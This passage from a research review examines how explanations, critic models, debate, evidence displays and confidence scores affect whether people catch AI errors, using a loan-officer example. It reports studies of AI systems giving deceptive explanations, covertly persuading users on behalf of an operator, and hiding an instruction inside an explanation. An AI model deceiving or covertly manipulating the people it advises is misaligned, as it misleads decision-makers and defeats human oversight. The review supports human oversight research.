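He and colleagues suspected that participants in the loan experiment had a false sense of understanding, which the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil named the "illusion of explanatory depth" in 2002. Rozenblit and Keil asked people how well they understood everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets, then had them write a step-by-step explanation of how each one works. People rated their understanding lower after trying to explain the devices.

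An explainer agent can encourage the illusion because following an explanation is much easier than producing one. An officer who reads that a model refused an applicant because of a short credit history may feel they know how the model treats credit history, yet have no idea what it would do if the applicant's income doubled. No one asks them this in ordinary work, so they have no occasion to notice the gap. This fits Hong and Roth's finding that GPT-4's explanations made people much more confident about predicting its answers but hardly more accurate.

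Evidence that the illusion causes over-reliance is indirect. In the experiment by Danry and colleagues, people who considered themselves knowledgeable about a headline's topic were slightly more likely to believe a false headline after a deceptive explanation. They may have overestimated their ability to judge the argument, but the researchers didn't test how much they knew. A high score on a test of careful thinking gave no significant protection either.

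People can also mistake an explainer's reasoning for their own. When Herdağdelen and colleagues asked the analysts to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word. Only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer, and just over half considered the recommendation more their own than the agent's. An analyst can adopt a good argument as their own, so repeating it isn't necessarily a fault. But a manager reading these justifications couldn't tell that a coin flip had influenced the method.

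Professional experience may make people's explanations of their own decisions more convincing without making them more accurate. The Transmitter describes an experiment in which researchers gave estate agents and students property listings with manipulated prices. The prices influenced both groups equally. The students admitted this, while the estate agents largely denied it and said they had relied on the property, the neighbourhood and their professional judgement.

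### When readers can find the error

A misleading explanation can still be better than none, because the reader can check it. An officer who sees only "approve" has no stated reason to check. If the explainer adds that the applicant has been in the same job for six years, but the applicant's payslips began only last month, the officer has a reason to doubt the recommendation.

Danry and colleagues found some support for this view. Some of their deceptive explanations were logically invalid, meaning the verdict wouldn't follow even if the reasons were true. People's belief in false headlines was 0.35 points lower after invalid explanations than after valid ones. The difference for true headlines was not significant.

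An officer who checks an explanation can catch an error only if it appears in the text and they have other evidence or enough knowledge to recognise it. An honest explainer with a wrong output will sometimes have to stretch the facts to fit, and an attentive officer may notice. If the explainer misleads by omission, the officer can confirm every sentence and still reach the wrong conclusion. To find what was left out, they would have to read the file themselves, which is the work the explanation was meant to save.

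Training on human approval makes the check harder, because it tends to remove the flaws that raters notice and leave the ones they miss. An officer with more time or better evidence than the raters could still catch some of these. If the operator is hostile, detection depends largely on how forcefully the explainer tries to persuade. In the financial scenarios of Sabour and colleagues, 28.9% of people mentioned signs of an ulterior motive when the adviser used psychological tactics, compared with 13.2% when it had a hidden aim but didn't use these tactics. The covert chatbot in the book experiment sold fewer sponsored books than the openly persuasive one, so an operator who wants to avoid detection may have to accept less influence.

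Readers must also suspect a problem before they will look for it. In the book experiment, only 22.3% of people who faced open persuasion reported any bias. Those who did were about 80% accurate in identifying the books the chatbot had promoted.

Even when some readers find the flaw, an explanation helps only if it leads readers to catch more errors than it persuades them to accept. It did so on the LSAT questions, where students had everything they needed to test each reason. With the news headlines, people had little to check the explanations against. Invalid arguments were less persuasive, but deceptive explanations overall still led people to believe more false headlines than a verdict alone did.

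## Designs that help people catch the AI's mistakes

A bank could get its loan officers to reject more of the advising model's mistakes by telling them to distrust it, but they would then reject more of its correct recommendations too. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, where the model was right 75% of the time, people overruled it in 30.5% of cases, and about two-thirds of the recommendations they overruled were correct. A useful design has to make people better at telling wrong recommendations from right ones, without taking more time and effort than they will accept.

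### Deciding before the advice arrives

*Cognitive forcing* interrupts people when they would otherwise accept an answer without thinking. The idea comes from medicine and aviation, where checklists serve the same purpose. In the simplest version, a loan officer reads the file and records a decision before seeing the model's recommendation. The officer then notices any disagreement and can compare their own reasons with the model's.

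Buçinca and colleagues (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this and two other forms with 199 people, who looked at pictures of meals and picked out the ingredient with the most carbohydrate. A simulated AI identified it correctly 75% of the time. In the forcing designs, people decided first and could then revise, waited 30 seconds for the AI's suggestion, or had to click to see it. In the ordinary designs, the suggestion and an explanation appeared at once. The table gives the share of correct choices:

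| | When the AI was wrong | All cases |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 49% | 42% |
| Suggestion and explanation at once | 8% | 56% |
| Cognitive forcing | 27% | 57% |

Forcing designs more than tripled people's accuracy on the cases the AI got wrong, though people with no AI still did far better on those cases. Overall accuracy hardly changed. The AI was wrong in a quarter of cases, so a 19-point gain on those would by itself raise overall accuracy by almost 5 points. People must have lost most of that gain on the cases the AI got right, where the published averages imply that their accuracy fell from about 72% to 67%. People rated the forcing designs as more complex than the ordinary ones but no more mentally demanding.

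Later tests have been less encouraging. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 people reviewed AI-written plans and drafts, three of which contained an error. Before giving a verdict, some people answered questions about the plan's hidden assumptions, some about what would happen if a step changed, some both and some neither. None of the groups that answered questions differed significantly in over-reliance from the group that answered none. According to the abstract, the assumption questions reduced over-reliance most effectively, but they did so only in comparison with the what-if questions. In a further analysis that allowed for differences between participants, people who answered the assumption questions were less likely to judge the work correctly than people who answered none.

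*AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a trial with 373 people in which AI recommendations biased judgements of psychiatric patients' risk of violence, and three forcing designs failed to reduce that bias. The failure was greatest among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking.

Deciding first also gives no protection when the person and the model make the same mistake. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) had 283 people predict whether university students would drop out, then showed them an AI's prediction, in most cases with an explanation. When the AI agreed with them, people took about half as long over their final decision and switched answers in only 0.68% of cases. In one explanation, the researchers hid an instruction telling readers to choose the wrong answer. Of the people who saw that explanation, 87% missed the instruction, and in every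 case the AI had agreed with their first choice. People's accuracy rose from 65.5% to 72.3% after they saw the advice, but the AI alone was right 73% of the time.

### Evidence without a verdict

An explainer agent can show a person the material that a decision depends on and leave out the conclusion. The person doesn't have to search for the material but still has to make the judgement. The best test of this design is *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025), a study of people who check facts. It used 1,918 sentences from replies by Google's Gemini models. An AI fact-checker split each sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict.

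The fact-checker was right about 87.7% of the sentences, compared with 75.1% for individual people. But on the 280 sentences where it was least confident, it was right only 60.5% of the time, while a majority vote of unaided people was right 71.3% of the time. The researchers showed different parts of the fact-checker's output to separate groups of about 72 people each and compared how well individuals in each group judged those 280 sentences.

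Only one display helped people when the fact-checker was right and did no harm when it was wrong. It showed the search results and selected quotations, but not the fact-checker's reasoning or verdict. With this display, people's accuracy rose from 71.3% to 79.3% when the verdict was right. When the verdict was wrong, their accuracy was 64.0%, compared with 61.5% for people without help, a difference that could be due to chance. People who also saw the reasoning and verdict reached 86% when the fact-checker was right, but did significantly worse than unaided people when it was wrong, so the gain and the loss roughly cancelled out.

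Jain and colleagues counted the fact-checker as wrong if its final verdict was wrong, even if it had found good evidence. The display may have worked partly because many errors came after the search. If the search had missed the deciding document, people would have had no sign that anything was missing.

The researchers also combined this display with a filter. They kept the fact-checker's verdict wherever it was confident and used a majority vote of people with the evidence display for the other 280 sentences. Accuracy across all the sentences was 91.3%, compared with 89.3% when the people had no help. They chose the confidence threshold on the same sentences they used to measure accuracy, so accuracy might be slightly lower on new material. Each sentence sent to people also needed several of them to judge it.

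Evidence may help people catch errors even when they can see the AI's verdict. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) gave 208 people an AI's verdicts on public claims, such as whether windmills ever generate as much energy as it takes to build them. People could click to open two source documents for each claim, and 64% of them opened both every time. They accepted 73.4% of the right verdicts and 35.7% of the wrong ones, so they caught about 64% of the errors. Adding a written explanation made no significant difference to either acceptance rate.

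That error-catching rate is higher than the 7% to 30% in the loan experiment, but the task was easier in one respect, because people could reject a verdict by choosing to "do more research" without having to find the right answer. The researchers had also removed the names of the sources, and some people took the presence of statistics as a sign that a document was reliable.

In a hypothetical lending case, an applicant's bank statements for the past year show a salary of €2,000 a month for eight months, a severance payment of €8,000 in the eighth month, and no salary since. The advising model averages the €24,000 in deposits over the year, calculates an income of €2,000 a month, and wrongly recommends approval. An ordinary explanation would cite "an average income of €2,000 a month", which is true but suggests a steady job. An evidence display would list the deposits with their dates, and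 an officer who read to the end would see that the salary had stopped. The officer could still miss this if the display listed only the nine deposits behind the average and left out the four empty months after them.

HANSEL opens the web pages behind an agent's answer. It relies on the same principle but still shows the answer, which may be why people worked faster with it, though they were not clearly more accurate.

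### Arguments for each option

Tim Miller's proposal for "evaluative AI" goes further than an evidence display. The system sets out the evidence for and against each possible decision and recommends none of them. A loan officer would see the evidence for and against both approving and refusing the loan. The aim is for people to reason from the evidence to a decision, rather than start with a recommendation and check whether the evidence supports it.

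Few trials have tested the idea in full. *AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself* (Reicherts, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes two studies. In an earlier experiment on classifying texts, a balanced analysis and a direct recommendation each had advantages. In an aviation study, pilots accepted continuous support more readily than recommendations and relied on it less blindly. They decided faster when they had both.

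Showing people several options doesn't by itself stop them from choosing the model's mistake. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected judgements from 416 people on eight sets of tasks, including spotting deceptive replies and unsafe plans by AI agents. In one design, people saw up to three candidate answers in random order, each with a short rationale, and weren't told which answer the model preferred.

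On questions that the model got wrong, a vote of three people was right 36.7% of the time without help and 20.6% of the time with the candidate answers. When the model's preferred answer was wrong but another candidate was right, people who chose from the list picked the right one only 11% of the time on one set of tasks and 16% on another. The researchers caution that these comparisons are observational, so something other than the display may have contributed. The design gave only reasons in favour of each answer, so the trial can't show how much the reasons against, which Miller's proposal includes, would have helped.

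Reicherts and colleagues tested a different way to keep people reasoning for themselves. Their system, ExtendAI, asks people to write down their decision and reasons, then inserts its comments into their text. The 21 participants adjusted a portfolio of investment funds for a fictional, cautious 40-year-old, once with ExtendAI and once with a system that recommended funds. ExtendAI fit better with people's thinking and led to slightly better portfolios, while the recommendations gave people more new ideas and took less effort. Participants were evenly split on which system they preferred.

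The trial had so few people that the difference in outcomes is only suggestive. It also could not measure how often people caught errors, because there is no single correct portfolio. The main weakness of ExtendAI's design is that it has less to comment on when a person has overlooked a whole line of argument.

### A second model as critic

A critic looks for faults in the advising model's output, unlike an ordinary explainer, which looks for reasons to support it. OpenAI tested a critic for computer code, called CriticGPT, in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024). The researchers paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and to record what they had done. The contractors then ranked critiques of the altered code, and the researchers used the rankings to train CriticGPT. Because the contractors knew where the bugs were, they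 could tell whether a critique had found one or only sounded thorough.

CriticGPT found many more of the inserted bugs than experienced contractors did, although the contractors took a median of about 50 minutes per review. It also reported bugs that didn't exist. Longer critiques contained more real bugs and more invented ones, so the researchers generated 28 versions of each critique and chose between them with the formula

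score = predicted quality + *λ* × number of passages criticised

A larger *λ* favours longer critiques, which miss fewer bugs but raise more false alarms. When contractors started from CriticGPT's draft, they caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT did alone and reported fewer that didn't exist. They often deleted its comments and less often added their own, so they helped mainly by removing false criticisms.

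More recent critics find a large share of errors, but researchers don't always count the false alarms. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best AI system caught 71, the worst caught 30, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven they all missed were omissions, which Litvak had made by deleting information. Combining critics would also combine their false criticisms, which Litvak did not measure. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) describes reactions to AI reviews at AAAI-26, a large AI conference. Respondents valued the reviews for catching technical errors that human reviewers had overlooked, but complained that they nitpicked and misread papers.

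Both counts matter. Suppose 20 of a bank's 100 recommendations are wrong, and a critic objects to 14 of those and to 24 of the 80 right ones. Officers then have 38 objections to review, 14 of them sound. If they uphold 80% of the sound objections and 25% of the unsound ones, they correct about 11 errors and overturn 6 right recommendations. If they instead uphold half of the unsound ones, they overturn 12 right recommendations, and the critic does slightly more harm than good.

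People find it hard to tell when an AI reviewer is wrong, even in their own field. In *EduPanel* (2026), education experts checked an AI system's assessments of teaching videos. They caught 44% of the errors researchers had planted and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct assessments. A shared critique can also make people's judgements more alike. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) reports that four people who read the same AI critique of a paper rated it 5, 5, 5 and 6, while the conference's original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. This is one small comparison, but an organisation that pays several reviewers for independent opinions should show them the critique only after they have formed those opinions.

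In the severance case, a good critic would object that the average includes a one-off payment and that no salary has arrived for four months. The officer could confirm this from the statements in under a minute. The critic might also object that the employer's name is spelt two ways, which the officer would have to look into and dismiss. A critic that received only the average and the recommendation couldn't find the problem.

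Like a filter, a critic may make the same mistakes as the advising model. Shi and colleagues found a correlation of 0.60 between the errors of two AI models, Claude Sonnet and Gemini, but only 0.41 between the errors of people and models. An officer who relies on a second model to find faults could therefore lose some of the independence that makes a human check worthwhile.

### Two models debating

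Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed AI debate in 2018. Two models argue for opposite answers, and a person who knows less than they do decides which is right. The method depends on the assumption that a lie is harder to defend than to expose.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested debate with 68 people who judged claims about COVID-19. Half of them held mainstream views on the subject and half were sceptical. In the debates, two copies of GPT-4o argued opposite sides for three rounds, and the judge could question them. In the comparison condition, a single copy argued for an assigned answer, which was right about half the time. Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after a debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% after talking to the single copy. Each task took about 11 minutes.

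A larger experiment gave results in the same direction. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, recruited 507 people across five conditions and asked them about unfamiliar topics in science and technology. Reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. With a single adviser, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. The debate group started 10 points lower, so it had more room to improve, and its final lead of 9 points could be due to chance in groups of this size. When the researchers combined several people's answers, weighted by confidence, accuracy after a debate reached 65.3%.

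Both studies compared debate with an adviser that was right only about half the time, and most banks would not use such a model. The results that Rahman and colleagues published make it possible to estimate what would happen with a better one. People agreed with the single adviser in about 84% of cases when it was right and 63% when it was wrong, so they caught 37% of its errors. If the adviser is right with probability *p*, then

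accuracy with a single adviser = 0.84*p* + 0.37(1 − *p*)

A single adviser would match the 70% accuracy that people achieved after a debate if the advising model were right about 70% of the time. If the model were right 80% of the time, a single adviser would give about 75%, so debate would lower overall accuracy. Debate would still help people catch errors. If people judge a debate equally well whichever side the model would have taken, they would reject about 70% of its wrong recommendations instead of 37%, but accept only 70% of its right ones instead of 84%. This estimate assumes that people would treat a more reliable adviser in the same way. Debate therefore seems best kept for cases where the model is unsure, or where accepting a wrong recommendation does far more damage than rejecting a right one.

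Jain and colleagues included a short form of debate, which showed people two complete AI arguments side by side. The debate didn't help people when the fact-checker's verdict was right or hurt them when the verdict was wrong, possibly because they ignored the arguments.

In the severance case, the model arguing for refusal would point out that the salary had stopped. Its opponent might reply that income still averaged €2,000 a month and that the applicant had never missed a payment. All three claims would be true, but the officer would know which dates to check. The opponent could also rebut the objection about the employer's name, so the officer wouldn't have to. The drawback is that one model must argue against a recommendation even when it is right. This makes every application look contested, whereas a critic can report that it found nothing wrong.

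### A probability, or no explanation

The simplest aid is a numerical estimate of how likely the recommendation is to be right. The estimate is *calibrated* if it matches the results over many cases, so that recommendations marked 90% are right nine times out of ten. It can help officers decide where to spend their time.

Suppose 20 of 100 recommendations are wrong. The model marks 60 of the 100 as 95% likely to be right, and 3 of those are wrong. It marks the other 40 as 57.5% likely to be right, and 17 of those are wrong. An officer with time to fully check 40 recommendations would find 17 errors by checking the second group, compared with about 8 by choosing at random.

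To help the officer choose, confidence scores must be calibrated and also separate right answers from wrong ones. A model that marked all 100 recommendations as 80% likely to be right would be perfectly calibrated if 80 of them were, but its scores wouldn't show the officer which ones to doubt. Shi and colleagues found that a randomly chosen right answer had a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one about 73% of the time for Sonnet and 68% for Gemini, compared with 50% for guessing.

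Confidence scores can influence people even when they are uninformative. Warren and colleagues chose claims so that the AI was right equally often at high and low certainty, so the percentage didn't indicate whether a verdict was correct. People still accepted 62.6% of the high-certainty verdicts and 46.5% of the low-certainty ones. In the DeepMind study, when the AI fact-checker was wrong, people who saw its verdict with a confidence score were significantly less accurate than unaided people. The drop was not significant for people who saw only the verdict.

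There is limited evidence that showing people confidence levels or probabilities may help them catch the AI's mistakes. In Chen and colleagues' meal-planning experiment, accuracy rose significantly among the 18 people who saw confidence levels, but not among the 18 who answered reflective questions from the AI. In Cohen and colleagues' visual puzzles, people were better at catching errors when shown probabilities than when shown explanations, but the difference was not significant.

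A general warning gives the officer less information than a number for each case, and results conflict on whether such warnings help. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute report that warnings reduced a biased AI's influence on people classifying fictitious tissue samples. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) cites a randomised trial in medical education in which the familiar notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not help.

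Leaving out the explanation is also reasonable if people can read the evidence instead. Warren and colleagues' participants were more likely to open all the evidence when they had no written explanation (83%) than when they had one (55% to 57%). They were about equally good at telling right verdicts from wrong ones with or without an explanation, so the explanations may have saved some reading but did not improve decisions.

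### Experts, lay people and hurried reviewers

Experts have the most to gain from deciding before they see the AI's advice, because their first answer is often sound and, as the dermatology experiments found, seeing the advice first can make them defer to it more. They can also make better use of an AI critic, if they can quickly recognise an unsound objection. The contractors in the CriticGPT study had a median of five years' experience with the programming language they were reviewing.

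People may need less help as they improve. Jain and colleagues repeated their experiment after participants had practised. Participants' individual accuracy without help had risen from 75.1% to 82.7% across all sentences. On the difficult sentences, showing evidence no longer made a significant difference, and showing the full output with a verdict and confidence score made people less accurate than giving them no help. The participants were online workers, not professional fact-checkers, but a bank that tests a display on trainees should test it again a year later.

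Asking people to decide first protects lay people less, because they often have no reliable first answer. Showing them evidence has the best support, since both the DeepMind study and that of Warren and colleagues used online participants without specialist training. But the evidence has to be something lay people can understand, such as a quotation from a news article, and a close-up of a mole probably isn't. Debate is the other option for lay people and may suit questions where the evidence needs interpreting.

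Hurried reviewers can't spend 11 minutes on each case, and forcing questions are likely to annoy them. For them, cutting the number of cases probably matters more than improving the display. In the DeepMind study, the filter sent people only 280 of the 1,918 sentences (15%), and people who had the evidence display took about four minutes per sentence. How well filtering works depends on how well the model's confidence identifies its errors. Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of tasks and methods for choosing between a person's answer and a model's. Even the best rule for each combination was on average 0.3 points less accurate than the person or the model alone, whichever was better.

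The largest gap in the evidence is about professionals at work. Most of these trials used online participants who had nothing to lose by accepting a wrong answer, and they gave everyone the same time limit or let people set their own pace. They therefore can't show which design still works when a loan officer has 50 files to finish by five o'clock. Trials of AI critics should also track the officer's final decisions and count how often false criticisms overturn correct recommendations. Trials of evaluative AI should compare it directly with a plain display of the evidence, because it is still unclear whether arranging evidence into arguments helps people or just makes the wrong answer more persuasive.
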